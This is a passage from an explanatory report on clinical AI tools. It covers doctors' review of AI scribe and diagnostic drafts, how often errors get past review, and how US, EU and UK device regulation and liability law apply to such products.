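Reviewing a g-AMIE case took the overseeing doctor about 40% less time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier AMIE study. Typing is slow, so the saving over an ordinary spoken visit could be much smaller. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the human groups' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were much longer. In interviews, seven of the overseeing doctors said they found editing mentally demanding because they were trying to make one text work for the patient, for other clinicians and for billing.

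### When editing made the diagnosis worse

The overseeing doctors thought about 40% of the sections they reviewed needed a clinically significant edit, most often in the Plan. They added missing tests and more urgent care. Vedadi and colleagues report that the doctors consistently corrected the system's confabulations.

However, the independent raters judged that the overseeing doctors' edits improved the differential in only 4 of g-AMIE's 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Editing helped more often when a person had done the interview, in 12 of the early-career doctors' cases and 10 of the other group's. The raters also thought the overseeing doctor had not edited the patient message appropriately in 26 of the 60 g-AMIE cases.

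Some of this could be an artefact. A list that starts out good has more room to get worse, and many edits to g-AMIE's notes only shortened them, for instance by deleting the reasons for each diagnosis. The raters could also see the correct answer, while the overseeing doctors could not. Even so, the trial offers little evidence that an experienced doctor's review reliably improves a good AI assessment.

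Review may still be worthwhile for the rare dangerous case, but 60 scenarios are too few to show how often it would prevent one. The cockpit gave doctors only two choices, and in the interviews they asked for others, such as phoning the patient, ordering a test directly or calling an ambulance. The trial therefore provides little evidence of what doctors with those options would have caught.

### Whether reviewers notice what is wrong

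Studies of scribe errors usually don't examine the doctor's review. Fox and colleagues counted the errors three products made, but did not measure how many a signing doctor would have caught. The closest evidence, from related tasks, suggests that careful readers miss a large share of omissions.

In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians looked for facts missing from medical summaries, with the source document available. Unaided, they found 50.4% of the omissions. When software flagged source sentences that the summary might have missed, coverage rose to 79.0%, but this figure includes every omission the software flagged, whether or not the clinician agreed that it mattered. The clinicians highlighted only about half of the flagged sentences, although all three found more real omissions with the software than without it.

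*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* collects two other measurements. Twelve radiologists caught 42% to 92% of the words missing from reports, averaging 61.8%. Those gaps were visible in the text, whereas a note that omits a symptom usually still reads normally. In a separate test of incorrect statements rather than omissions, two physicians correctly judged whether a text contained an error 81% and 69% of the time. Those scores include the error-free texts that the physicians correctly passed, so they don't measure the share of errors caught.

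A doctor signing a note may do better than these readers because they heard the conversation, or worse because they have less time and often no source to compare the note with. Doctors' own accounts suggest that their review habits differ. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of the 141 British GPs who were using scribes said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About 41% said they corrected nearly all of what the software wrote, while 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less. The second group may have had better software or read less carefully, but the survey doesn't show which.

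Delegates at a workshop run by the MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator, warned that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable. If so, halving the software's error rate would cut the number of errors that get through by less than half.

Fox and colleagues suggest that a doctor with little time focus on allergies and medicines, examinations that could not have happened, the patient's name and sex, the diagnosis the doctor gave aloud, and plans recorded as already carried out. Of the 46 verified findings in two groups of that last kind, 44 were rated critical. In one example, the note recorded a heart tracing as done that day, though the clinic had yet to arrange it. A colleague who read the note would have no reason to book the test. A short checklist like this takes very little effort, but nobody seems to have tested whether it helps doctors catch more errors.

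### How long careful review takes

The clinicians in *CARE* spent about 11 minutes on each review, with or without the flags. At that pace, a doctor with 20 visits a day would spend nearly four hours checking notes and, if unaided, would still miss half of the omissions. The documents in that study may have been longer than a typical visit note, but a one-minute review is clearly a different task from the one those clinicians did.

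Better AI drafts do not necessarily shorten physicians' review. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports and rated them about as good as their own. The physicians were still responsible for every statement, so they checked them all, and review took as long as before. Poor drafts add work. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors, at a health system where AI drafts the doctors' replies.

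The time scribes save therefore depends largely on doctors not checking everything. That may be reasonable for a routine follow-up visit but a poor trade when the note contains a new diagnosis.

### One serious error a week

In the California pilot by Taylor and colleagues, 5.3% of the drafts that doctors rated had at least one error that could cause serious or imminent harm if nobody corrected it. For a doctor with 20 visits a day:

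20 visits × 0.053 = 1.06 notes with a serious error per day

If the doctor's review catches 80% of them, 20% remain:

1.06 × 0.20 = 0.21 per day, or about one per five-day working week

The 80% catch rate is an assumption, and the *CARE* result suggests that it is too high for omissions. At 50%, between two and three such notes a week would enter the record. The rating measures the harm an error could do, and most of these notes would probably do none, because a colleague would ask again, a test would reveal the error or the patient would object.

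The 5.3% also excludes errors the doctors missed in their own drafts. If they noticed 80% of the affected notes, the true rate was about 6.6%, and about 1.3 affected notes a week would remain after review.

### Why a second check may add little

An obvious response is to add another check, such as a second clinician or an AI model that compares the note with the transcript. Suppose the first check misses 10% of errors and the second misses 20%. If the two are independent, so that a miss by one says nothing about the other, both miss the same error 2% of the time (0.10 × 0.20). But some errors are hard for everyone, and two checks then tend to miss the same ones. The general formula is:

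chance that both miss = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Here p and q are the two miss rates, and r is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 when the checks are independent. With r = 0.5, the calculation is:

0.10 × 0.20 + 0.5 × √(0.09 × 0.16) = 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08

So 8% of errors get past both checks, four times as many as if the checks were independent. The second check misses 20% of all errors, but 80% of those that the first check missed. For the doctor with about one serious error a day, one would get through roughly every 12 working days, compared with every 47 if the checks were independent. At a correlation of about 0.67, the highest possible with these miss rates, the second check would catch none of the errors that the first one missed.

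Nobody has measured this correlation for doctors and AI checkers, but there are good reasons to expect it to be well above zero. Both may rely on the same transcript, so if the software transcribed "three or four flights" as "three or four steps", the note will match the transcript and pass both checks. Both also miss many omissions.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested AI checkers on pairs of notes that differed only by a single error planted in one of them. When the error was an added or altered statement, the checkers scored the faulty note below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was a missing fact, the rate was 50% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

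Two methods did better by first listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note. One caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones, while the other caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both failed when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another. If the woman's ibuprofen were missing from her medicines but listed in the Plan as a drug to stop, the note could pass. A doctor skimming the note might well miss such an omission too, although no published study has measured how often people do.

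A second check is most useful when it draws on different information from the first. A reviewer with the recording can catch a transcription error, and a pharmacy record can expose a wrong dose. g-AMIE's step of reading its summary back to patients is valuable because they know things that neither the doctor nor the software has heard. But the wording of the summary matters. The woman with the sore knee might confirm that she takes one blood-pressure tablet and not mention ibuprofen, because she doesn't think of it as one of her medicines.

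## When regulators treat the tool as a medical device

A doctor's chance to review software can help catch errors, but under American law it can also exempt the software from medical device regulation. No regulator then checks how often the software is wrong before doctors start using it. European law has no such exemption.

Software can be a medical device in the United States if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk, and many makers must give the agency evidence before they can sell their devices. Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient. In 2016, Congress excluded some of this software from the definition of a device.

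### Four conditions for staying outside device law

The FDA interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and replaced with a new version on 29 January. Software has to meet all four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
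2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

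The table applies these conditions to four kinds of product. The entries are readings of the guidance, not FDA rulings on particular products.

| Condition | Plain scribe | Scribe that suggests diagnoses | Live diagnostic assistant | Patient-facing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Met if it only turns speech into text | Met if it works from the words alone | Met if it works from the words alone | Met for typed symptoms, but not for a photograph of a rash |
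| Medical information | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Recommendations to a professional | It makes none, so other exclusions matter more | Met by a list of possible diagnoses | Met by a list, but not by an alarm for an emergency | Not met, because the user is a patient |
| Basis open to review | Little to review beyond what was said | Depends on what the draft shows the doctor | Depends on what the screen shows, and not met for urgent decisions | Not met, because no professional reviews it |

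The condition on medical information is the easiest to meet, because the FDA counts symptoms and anything else doctors and patients would normally discuss when making a decision. A single blood result also counts, but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses it remains a device.

Sound can also count as a signal, and the FDA's examples of devices include software that diagnoses bronchitis or a sinus infection from the sound of a cough or of recited sentences. An AI scribe that transcribes "I've had this cough for three weeks" only records the patient's words. If it also used the sound of the cough to suggest a diagnosis, as some researchers building models that work directly from audio might want, it would probably become a device.

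Cameras raise the same problem, because the FDA treats any image that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image, even if someone took it for another reason. For the woman with the sore knee, analysing video of her eyelids would be AMIE's most likely way to detect her anaemia, but a version that did this would fail the condition on images and come under device law.

A scribe that only writes down what people said recommends nothing, so it fits more naturally under the 2016 law's separate exclusions for administrative software and for many electronic patient records. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports the FDA's view that some uses of AI for clinical documentation may fall outside the agency's jurisdiction. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, is more cautious in *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered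 Medical Devices* (2026), advising companies to look again at documentation tools that also generate clinical content. A scribe that infers a diagnosis the doctor never stated would be one of these tools.

### When the software gives only one diagnosis

Under its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated decision support software as a device if it gave a single answer rather than a list of options. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that the agency was imposing conditions with no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

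The 2026 guidance relaxes this rule. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. One of the guidance's examples, which closely resembles the products in this field, is software that gives a professional a differential diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. The software may offer a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", and the professional is supposed to review, revise and finalise the result.

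Lawyers disagree about the change. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* treats it as a significant departure that allows software with a single recommendation to count as a non-device. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* describes it as confusing, because the FDA kept its statement that software giving a specific diagnostic output fails the condition on recommendations. The guidance better supports the narrower reading, because enforcement discretion doesn't move a product outside the legal definition of a device. The FDA can change its enforcement policy by issuing new guidance, as it has just done, but only Congress can change the exemption.

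The new policy also depends on someone judging the alternatives improbable, and in practice the software makes that judgment when it shows one diagnosis instead of five. It can be confident and wrong, as AMIE sometimes was in Boston. If nobody has asked the woman about painkillers, heavy periods may look like the only reasonable explanation for her low iron. The doctor would then see a single confident suggestion when a list might have prompted another question.

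### What a doctor must be able to review

The FDA recommends that developers meet the condition on independent review by giving the professional four kinds of information:

- the purpose of the software, and the users and patients it is meant for
- the information it needs, and how to obtain it
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested it, including the data and the results of validation studies
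- details of the particular patient, including anything missing or unexpected in the input

These recommendations are not binding, and a developer may use another approach. But the FDA's examples show that a short explanation may not be enough. In one example, software reads a patient's record and suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and clearly described its purpose. The FDA still counts it as a device because the doctor can't see exactly which information it used, how independent the training and test data were, or which factors led to the recommendation.

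An assistant built on a general-purpose LLM could have trouble with all three points. The company that sells it may know little about the model's training data, and a fluent explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. An assistant that matches each suggestion to a named guideline and to the patient's own words would have a stronger case.

The recommendation about missing information would be especially valuable for software that works from conversation. An assistant could display "non-prescription medicines: not asked" beside its list, so the doctor would know to ask about them. The FDA also says that recommendations should rest on inputs that do not omit material information. No developer can promise that for a ten-minute conversation, but software can at least show which standard questions nobody asked.

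Software for urgent decisions fails the condition on review whatever it displays, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check its recommendation. The FDA lists an alarm for stroke or sepsis as a device, and its enforcement discretion does not cover a tool that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours. A live assistant could therefore fall outside device law when it helps with two months of tiredness, but within it when it warns that a breathless patient may have a clot in the lung. The FDA has a separate policy for assessing the device part of products that combine both kinds of function. A developer might try to avoid the problem by declaring that its assistant is not for emergencies, but patients don't arrive already sorted into urgent and non-urgent cases.

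### Why the exemption depends on real review

The statute refers to software "intended for the purpose of enabling" a professional to review its recommendations, so a developer can satisfy that wording by supplying the right information. None of the four conditions requires anyone to measure whether doctors read that information or whether it helps them reject bad advice.

The exemption makes sense if doctors usually do both, because the doctor, with the patient in the room, then provides the safeguard that the FDA otherwise would. If they don't, the law has removed one check because of another that often fails. In the Madrid simulation, doctors seemed to follow the assistant's wrong suggestions about as readily as its right ones. An FDA reviewer who saw that result might reasonably ask for a different display or a warning, but under the exemption the developer never has to show it to the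 FDA.

The FDA takes automation bias seriously in principle. Its guidance includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt, which is what happens when an assistant never mentions painkillers. Cooley points out that the agency supports this concern with a single 2004 article, published by an aeronautics institute, and that many doctors routinely make urgent decisions. The criticism of the citation is fair, but newer trials with doctors provide better evidence, including the one in Pakistan where planted errors lowered their scores. The Pakistan trial also suggests that automation bias is not limited to emergencies, since the doctors were working through written cases with no patient waiting.

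A different rule would make the exemption depend on evidence that doctors review the product's suggestions, such as a test in which they use it on cases where some of its suggestions are wrong. The FDA already says that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether they meet the condition. It does not ask for such a test in every case, and requiring one would make it harder for small companies to offer simple, useful tools.

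### Chatbots for patients

Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers doesn't qualify for the exemption. The FDA says such functions meet the definition of a device, though under other policies it chooses not to enforce device requirements for some low-risk products.

Much then depends on what a chatbot is for. A company that sells a symptom checker has stated a medical purpose, but one that offers a general assistant can say that it provides information and does not diagnose, even though many of its users ask about their symptoms. Hall Render advises companies to consider realistic outputs and interactions as well as their own statements of intended use. If a regulator did the same, a product that tells a user with an asthma attack to see a doctor within 48 hours would be hard to describe as purely educational.

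On paper, the FDA's approach therefore puts the strictest rules on tools that work without a doctor's oversight. But the general chatbots that most patients use have reached the public without device review.

### The FDA's two axes for generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. According to the FDA's introductory web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether the agency already has the legal authority to do what it discusses. The most detailed account of the paper is Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review and has lobbied for some of the paper's ideas.

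The paper places each function of a device on two axes. One shows how independently the function acts, and Crowell & Moring lists its four positions:

| Position | Example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing action | A risk score for a future cardiovascular event |
| Gives information that directs action | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care |
| Takes action under a professional's supervision | A diagnosis or an order that a doctor oversees |
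| Takes action fully autonomously | A prescription with no professional involved |

The other axis rates how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Advice to use hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, although both are only information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The FDA would ask for more evidence as a function moved up either axis.

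On this grid, a list of possible diagnoses for a doctor to consider would probably count as information. Crowell & Moring reports that assigning a diagnosis counts as taking action, so a scribe that fills in the Assessment for a doctor to sign might belong one or two positions further along the axis. The same words could be classified differently depending on whether they appear in a side panel or in the note.

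Hall Render explains that software's output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". This can also happen over the course of a conversation. A chatbot may begin with general information about tiredness and end by telling the woman that she can wait a month. The FDA is therefore considering whether to judge conversational tools on realistic whole conversations.

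Companies often add "talk to your doctor" to such advice, and accounts of the FDA's view of this phrase differ. Innolitics reports that it does not make an output that directs action any less directive. Hall Render says that it "may not", and Crowell & Moring says only that the agency is considering the question. The FDA's paper sets no policy, which fits the more cautious accounts. But Innolitics' version is more convincing on the substance, because a person who has just read that her symptoms are probably menopause has less reason to see a doctor soon, and the disclaimer does little to change that.

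Patients may also be less able than professionals to recognise a wrong answer, so the same output could receive a higher risk rating when a patient sees it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA links this to the condition on independent review, although the agency's paper does not change the existing policy on decision support. The FDA also asks about generalists who use tools built for specialists, and about systems that send too many or too few people to hospital.

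### Testing a device as hospitals test doctors

No developer can test an open-ended system on everything a patient might type. The FDA's idea is to evaluate it more like a doctor, who passes exams and then works under supervision without having seen every possible case. The developer would test in two stages, using the finished product and not the underlying model alone.

The benchmarking stage could cover up to ten abilities, and several correspond closely to known failures of conversational AI. In Innolitics' summary, they include:

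- recognising an emergency as it develops, without giving too much reassurance
- showing uncertainty instead of false confidence
- asking follow-up questions, building a complete differential and avoiding premature closure
- giving consistent answers when the wording or order of the input changes
- working equally well across accents, dialects and levels of literacy

The clinical stage would then show whether the results hold in practice. The options range from running the system on old patient data to a prospective trial. They also include interviews with actors, having clinicians judge real cases, and shadow deployment, in which the system runs during real care but nobody sees its output, much as the Madrid researchers hid their assistant in some consultations. Where there is no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with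 a median clinician.

That last comparison would set a low bar if the doctors had to work by typed chat, as they did in the AMIE trials with actors. Shadow deployment can measure how accurate the suggestions are but not what doctors do with them, and an assistant's benefit or harm depends on both.

The FDA's most contested question is whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring once a product is on sale. That monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real conversations and watching for a decline in performance. Innolitics strongly supports this trade, arguing that a study before launch tests one version of a model on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. Generative products do change quickly, as AMIE did during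 the Boston study, and a company that rents a model may find that the supplier has changed it.

The argument works best for failures that can be detected afterwards. A repeated benchmark would probably reveal that an update had made the system worse at recognising asthma attacks, but not that the system had failed to ask a particular woman about ibuprofen. A clinician might notice the omission, but only if her conversation was in the sample reviewed. Patients would also be using the product while its developer gathered the evidence, so the trade is easier to defend for a low-risk function than for one that could miss a stroke.

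When device makers rent models from other companies, the FDA suggests that the model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their training data, known failures and updates, which the device makers could then cite. The device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe. Innolitics notes that the FDA asks what would make such a file useful when developers have little incentive to disclose.

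### What the paper leaves open, and what commenters want

The FDA's discussion paper does not answer the hardest question for the four products here, which is whether they are devices at all. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points this out and adds that the FDA does not explain how the two axes relate to the three existing device classes. Formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA took a similar route with earlier kinds of AI, publishing a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and important guidance followed years later.

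Sources disagree about whether any regulated generative AI device exists yet. Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared UpDoc, a narrow product that a clinician supervises, in December 2025. An LLM handles the conversation, and a fixed protocol determines the medical decisions. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported after the discussion paper came out that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Both reports could be right if their writers disagree about whether a chatbot combined with fixed rules counts as such a device.

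The comment period closed on 19 October 2026 with more than 500 submissions. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes the advice as competing and widely varied, so the number of comments is little help in predicting what the FDA will do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks the FDA to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. The Chamber, whose members include device makers, model developers and health systems, warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access and discourage investment.

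The American Medical Association has a different emphasis. Before the paper came out, it had called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Almost everyone can endorse risk-based rules. The main dispute is over how much evidence a developer should need before the first patient uses the product, and who should pay for the monitoring that would replace any evidence not required up front.

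### States that regulate the doctor or waive the rules

The FDA regulates products, while American states license doctors and decide what counts as practising medicine. A state can therefore require a doctor's review even where the FDA does not. A 2025 Texas law lets practitioners use AI to help with diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. Since January 2025, California clinics have had to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health, unless a licensed professional read and reviewed the message first. This gives clinics an incentive to review, since review removes a duty, as it does under the federal exemption. Neither the California law nor the federal exemption measures how careful the review was.

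Utah, by contrast, allows its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to grant companies temporary relief from state rules so that they can test products. In January 2026 the state announced such an arrangement with Doctronic, which offers an AI health chatbot. The software may renew certain prescriptions for people with chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. At launch the list covered about 190 common medicines and excluded addictive painkillers and drugs for attention disorders. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software acted alone.

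The pilot covers only prescription renewals. A human clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and the software decides only whether it is safe to continue. Still, a doctor might notice a problem at a renewal. A system that renewed the blood-pressure tablets of the woman with the sore knee would need to ask about ibuprofen, which can raise blood pressure and, combined with some blood-pressure drugs, harm the kidneys.

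Relief from state rules also doesn't change federal law, so Utah can decide that a renewal needs no doctor but not whether the software is a medical device. On the FDA's grid, software that renews prescriptions without a doctor would be fully autonomous, and the consequences would depend on the drug.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the maker's intended purpose, but it has no exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls in class IIa, the second-lowest of four classes. It rises to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Other medical software falls in class I.

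Read literally, the rule would put almost any general diagnostic assistant in class III, since a missed heart attack can kill. Guidance from the EU's device authorities softens this by making the class also depend on how strongly the software's information influences the decision, so the European scheme resembles the FDA's two axes. The boundary between class I and class IIa matters most in practice, because the maker of an ordinary class I product can declare its own compliance, while an independent assessor called a notified body must examine any product in class IIa or above.

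A scribe that only records a conversation can stay outside the EU regulation. Once its maker intends the note's Assessment to help a doctor reach a diagnosis, the scribe is likely to be at least class IIa, even if a doctor signs the note. American and European rules therefore differ most on scribes that suggest diagnoses and on live assistants. A company could sell the same product in the United States without device review but need an outside assessment to sell it in the EU.

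The AI Act, a separate EU law, adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. A medical device is high-risk under the Act if it contains or consists of AI and needs assessment by a notified body. This covers most diagnostic software in class IIa or above, but not a scribe in class I.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

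- understand what the system can and can't do
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore or override it
- stop the system

Under Article 26, a hospital that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This goes further than the American exemption, which requires only a reviewable basis. But Article 14, like the exemption, concerns what people are able to do. It sets no minimum share of errors that a doctor must catch, and a hospital could train its staff and still give them only one minute per note.

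Neither duty applies to these products yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment adopted in 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, including triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. A diagnostic assistant for a family practice would therefore normally have until August 2028, but a triage system for an emergency department could face the earlier date.

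The duties may change again before then. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of device law under which most of the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices. Device makers had complained about having to satisfy two overlapping laws. Meanwhile, the Medical Device Regulation still applies in full, including its requirements for clinical evidence and monitoring after sale.

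### The United Kingdom

Britain still bases its device rules on older European directives, which have no equivalent of Rule 11, so much diagnostic software can be in class I. For ordinary class I products, the MHRA relies on the maker's declaration. The maker registers the product, but no independent body has to examine its accuracy first.

The British position on scribes, however, is stricter than the American one. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, published guidance on ambient scribes in April 2025. Under this guidance, a tool that only produces a transcript, which the user can easily verify, is probably not a medical device. A tool that uses generative AI to summarise the conversation probably is, and NHS England asks for at least class I registration. This approach fits the evidence on where errors arise better than a rule based on diagnosis alone, since a summary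 can omit a patient's ibuprofen use without suggesting a diagnosis.

The NHS also has clinical safety standards that apply whether or not a product is a medical device. One requires the maker to identify and reduce hazards. Another requires the organisation using the software to do the same for its own setting and to put a qualified clinician in charge. Few American clinics have a comparable duty when they use an unregulated scribe.

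These rules work less well when individual GPs choose their own tools, as most did in the survey by Derksen and colleagues. They also depend on the maker's intended purpose. If a GP asks a registered scribe for a differential diagnosis, the registration does not cover that use, and the maker may never have tested it. The MHRA set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

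The table shows which products each regime covers. "Device" means that device law applies, even if the regulator chooses not to enforce it.

| Product | United States (FDA) | EU device law | EU AI Act, Article 14 (devices from August 2028) | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scribe | Usually not a device | Usually not a device if it only records what was said | Usually not covered | Probably a device if it summarises with generative AI, but not if it only transcribes |
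| Scribe that suggests diagnoses | Not a device if it offers a list with a reviewable basis; a device without enforcement if it properly offers only one diagnosis | Device, normally class IIa or higher | Covered | Device |
| Live diagnostic assistant | Same as above for routine decisions; a device for urgent ones | Device, normally class IIa or higher | Covered | Device |
| Patient-facing chatbot | Device if intended to give medical recommendations, though the FDA may not enforce the rules for low-risk functions | Device if intended for diagnosis or triage | Covered if it is a device in class IIa or higher | Device if intended for diagnosis or triage |

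## Who is liable when a patient is harmed

Device regulation governs what a company must do before it sells a product, but a patient who wants compensation for an injury usually has to sue. The court then applies older rules that judges developed for people and physical goods. It is still partly unclear how those rules apply to software that listens, writes notes and suggests diagnoses.

### Negligence, defective products and hospitals

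Most claims against doctors are for negligence. The patient must prove four things:

1. The defendant owed her a duty of care. A doctor owes one to every patient, but a software company she has never dealt with may deny it.
2. The defendant breached that duty. For a doctor, this means falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done. Other doctors give evidence about this as expert witnesses.
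3. The breach caused the harm, meaning that proper care would probably have prevented it.
4. She suffered harm that a court can compensate.

Many claims fail because the patient cannot prove that the mistake caused the harm, even when the mistake is obvious. Suppose a patient with a late cancer diagnosis had a 40% chance of survival with prompt treatment and has almost none now. Under the traditional rule she loses, because she would probably have died anyway. Some American states, however, allow a claim for the lost chance. Similar omissions from a note can also have different legal consequences. In the earlier example of a breathless patient, omitting the swollen calf meant the patient was not tested for a clot, but the test would have gone ahead without any mention of the week in bed, so only the first omission could support a claim.

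Product liability lets a patient harmed by a defective product sue its maker. The defect can be in how the maker built a particular item, in the design, or in the warnings and instructions. In principle, the patient doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, but American courts often want evidence that a safer design was feasible, which brings the claim closer to negligence.

American courts have often treated software as a service or as information, which would put it outside product liability, but that may be changing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, to the extent that they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. This was an early ruling about a companion chatbot, so it is only weak evidence of how courts might treat a medical one.

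In the United States, the learned intermediary rule gives makers of prescription drugs and medical devices a further defence. A maker who properly warns the doctor usually has no duty to warn the patient. A developer of diagnostic software would probably argue that the same rule applies. Federal law also blocks most state injury claims over the few devices that have gone through the FDA's most demanding approval process. Software that is not regulated as a medical device avoids that review but does not get this protection.

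A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence, though often not for that of independent doctors who work there. It can also be liable for its own negligence, such as choosing a poor tool, failing to train staff or ignoring reports of errors. A hospital would have trouble defending its choice of an AI scribe if it gave accuracy 4% of the points, as Supply Ontario did when approving vendors.

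### Four ways a patient could be harmed

The table sets out how these rules would probably apply in four situations. Details vary between countries and between American states.

| What happened | Likely defendants | What the patient must prove | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor follows a wrong suggestion | The doctor, the employer and perhaps the developer | A competent doctor would have checked or rejected it, and the right diagnosis would have come in time to help | Competent doctors make the same mistake in such cases |
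| The doctor overrides a right suggestion | The doctor and the employer | A competent doctor with the same facts would have acted on it | The doctor had sound reasons for doubt at the time |
| The scribe drops a symptom and the doctor signs | The doctor, the employer and the scribe's vendor | She mentioned the symptom, a careful review would have caught the gap, and the gap changed her care | For the doctor, that her care would have been the same; for the vendor, that the doctor had agreed to check the draft |
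| A chatbot reassures the patient before the visit | The chatbot's company, and the clinic if it supplied the chatbot | The company owed her a duty or sold a defective product, and she would otherwise have sought care sooner | The chatbot gave general information, she left out key facts, or she would have waited anyway |

Suppose an assistant ranks an underactive thyroid first for the woman with the sore knee, and her doctor orders a thyroid test without asking about painkillers. Her claim against the doctor barely depends on the software. If a competent doctor would have asked, relying on the assistant is no more an excuse than relying on a colleague's bad guess.

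The patient's claim against the developer is harder, because she must show that the suggestion made a difference. In the Madrid simulation, about 20 of the 29 diagnoses that matched a visible wrong suggestion would probably have been the same without it. A court could not find from these figures alone that the suggestion probably caused the error. But the study was small, and the true share due to the suggestion could be above half. The patient might also have better evidence, such as a recording in which the doctor was about to ask about medicines and then turned to the screen.

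Overriding a correct suggestion is legally riskier for a doctor in one respect than never thinking of the diagnosis, because the software keeps a record of the dismissed alert that is easy to explain to a court. Some of the Penda clinicians who ignored red alerts may have had good reasons, but any who did not write them down would have to reconstruct them years later if they were sued.

The standard of care could also shift. If most doctors came to rely on AI diagnostic tools, a patient could argue that a competent doctor would have consulted one. That argument would probably fail today, since only 17% of American doctors were using AI for assistive diagnosis in early 2026. An AMA brief on state policy already lists liability for "the use or non-use of AI tools" as an open question.

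Doctors may therefore feel exposed whether or not they follow an AI tool. In *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026) observe that clinicians feel at risk when they depart from an approved tool without recording why, and also when they follow it and the patient is harmed. They want clinicians to record their reasons in either case when the stakes are high. Those records would help in court, but writing them takes time from the visit.

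When an AI scribe omits a symptom, the first difficulty is proving that the patient mentioned it. A recording would settle the matter, but the clinic may have deleted it for privacy reasons. Without one, the signed note is evidence against the patient. The doctor heard the symptom, so blaming the draft amounts to admitting a poor review. However, the clinicians in *CARE* found only about half of the omissions in medical summaries, even with the source document open. A defence expert could use results like that to argue that competent doctors miss such gaps. A court might accept the argument, or it might conclude that the usual level of checking is too low, since courts occasionally rule that a whole profession's habits are inadequate.

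The harm may also occur in another doctor's clinic. If the first doctor remembered the dark stools and ordered the right test that day, leaving them out of the note did no harm at the time. But if a colleague read the note six months later and prescribed another anti-inflammatory drug, the patient could sue both doctors, and the second would have a good defence because they relied on a signed record.

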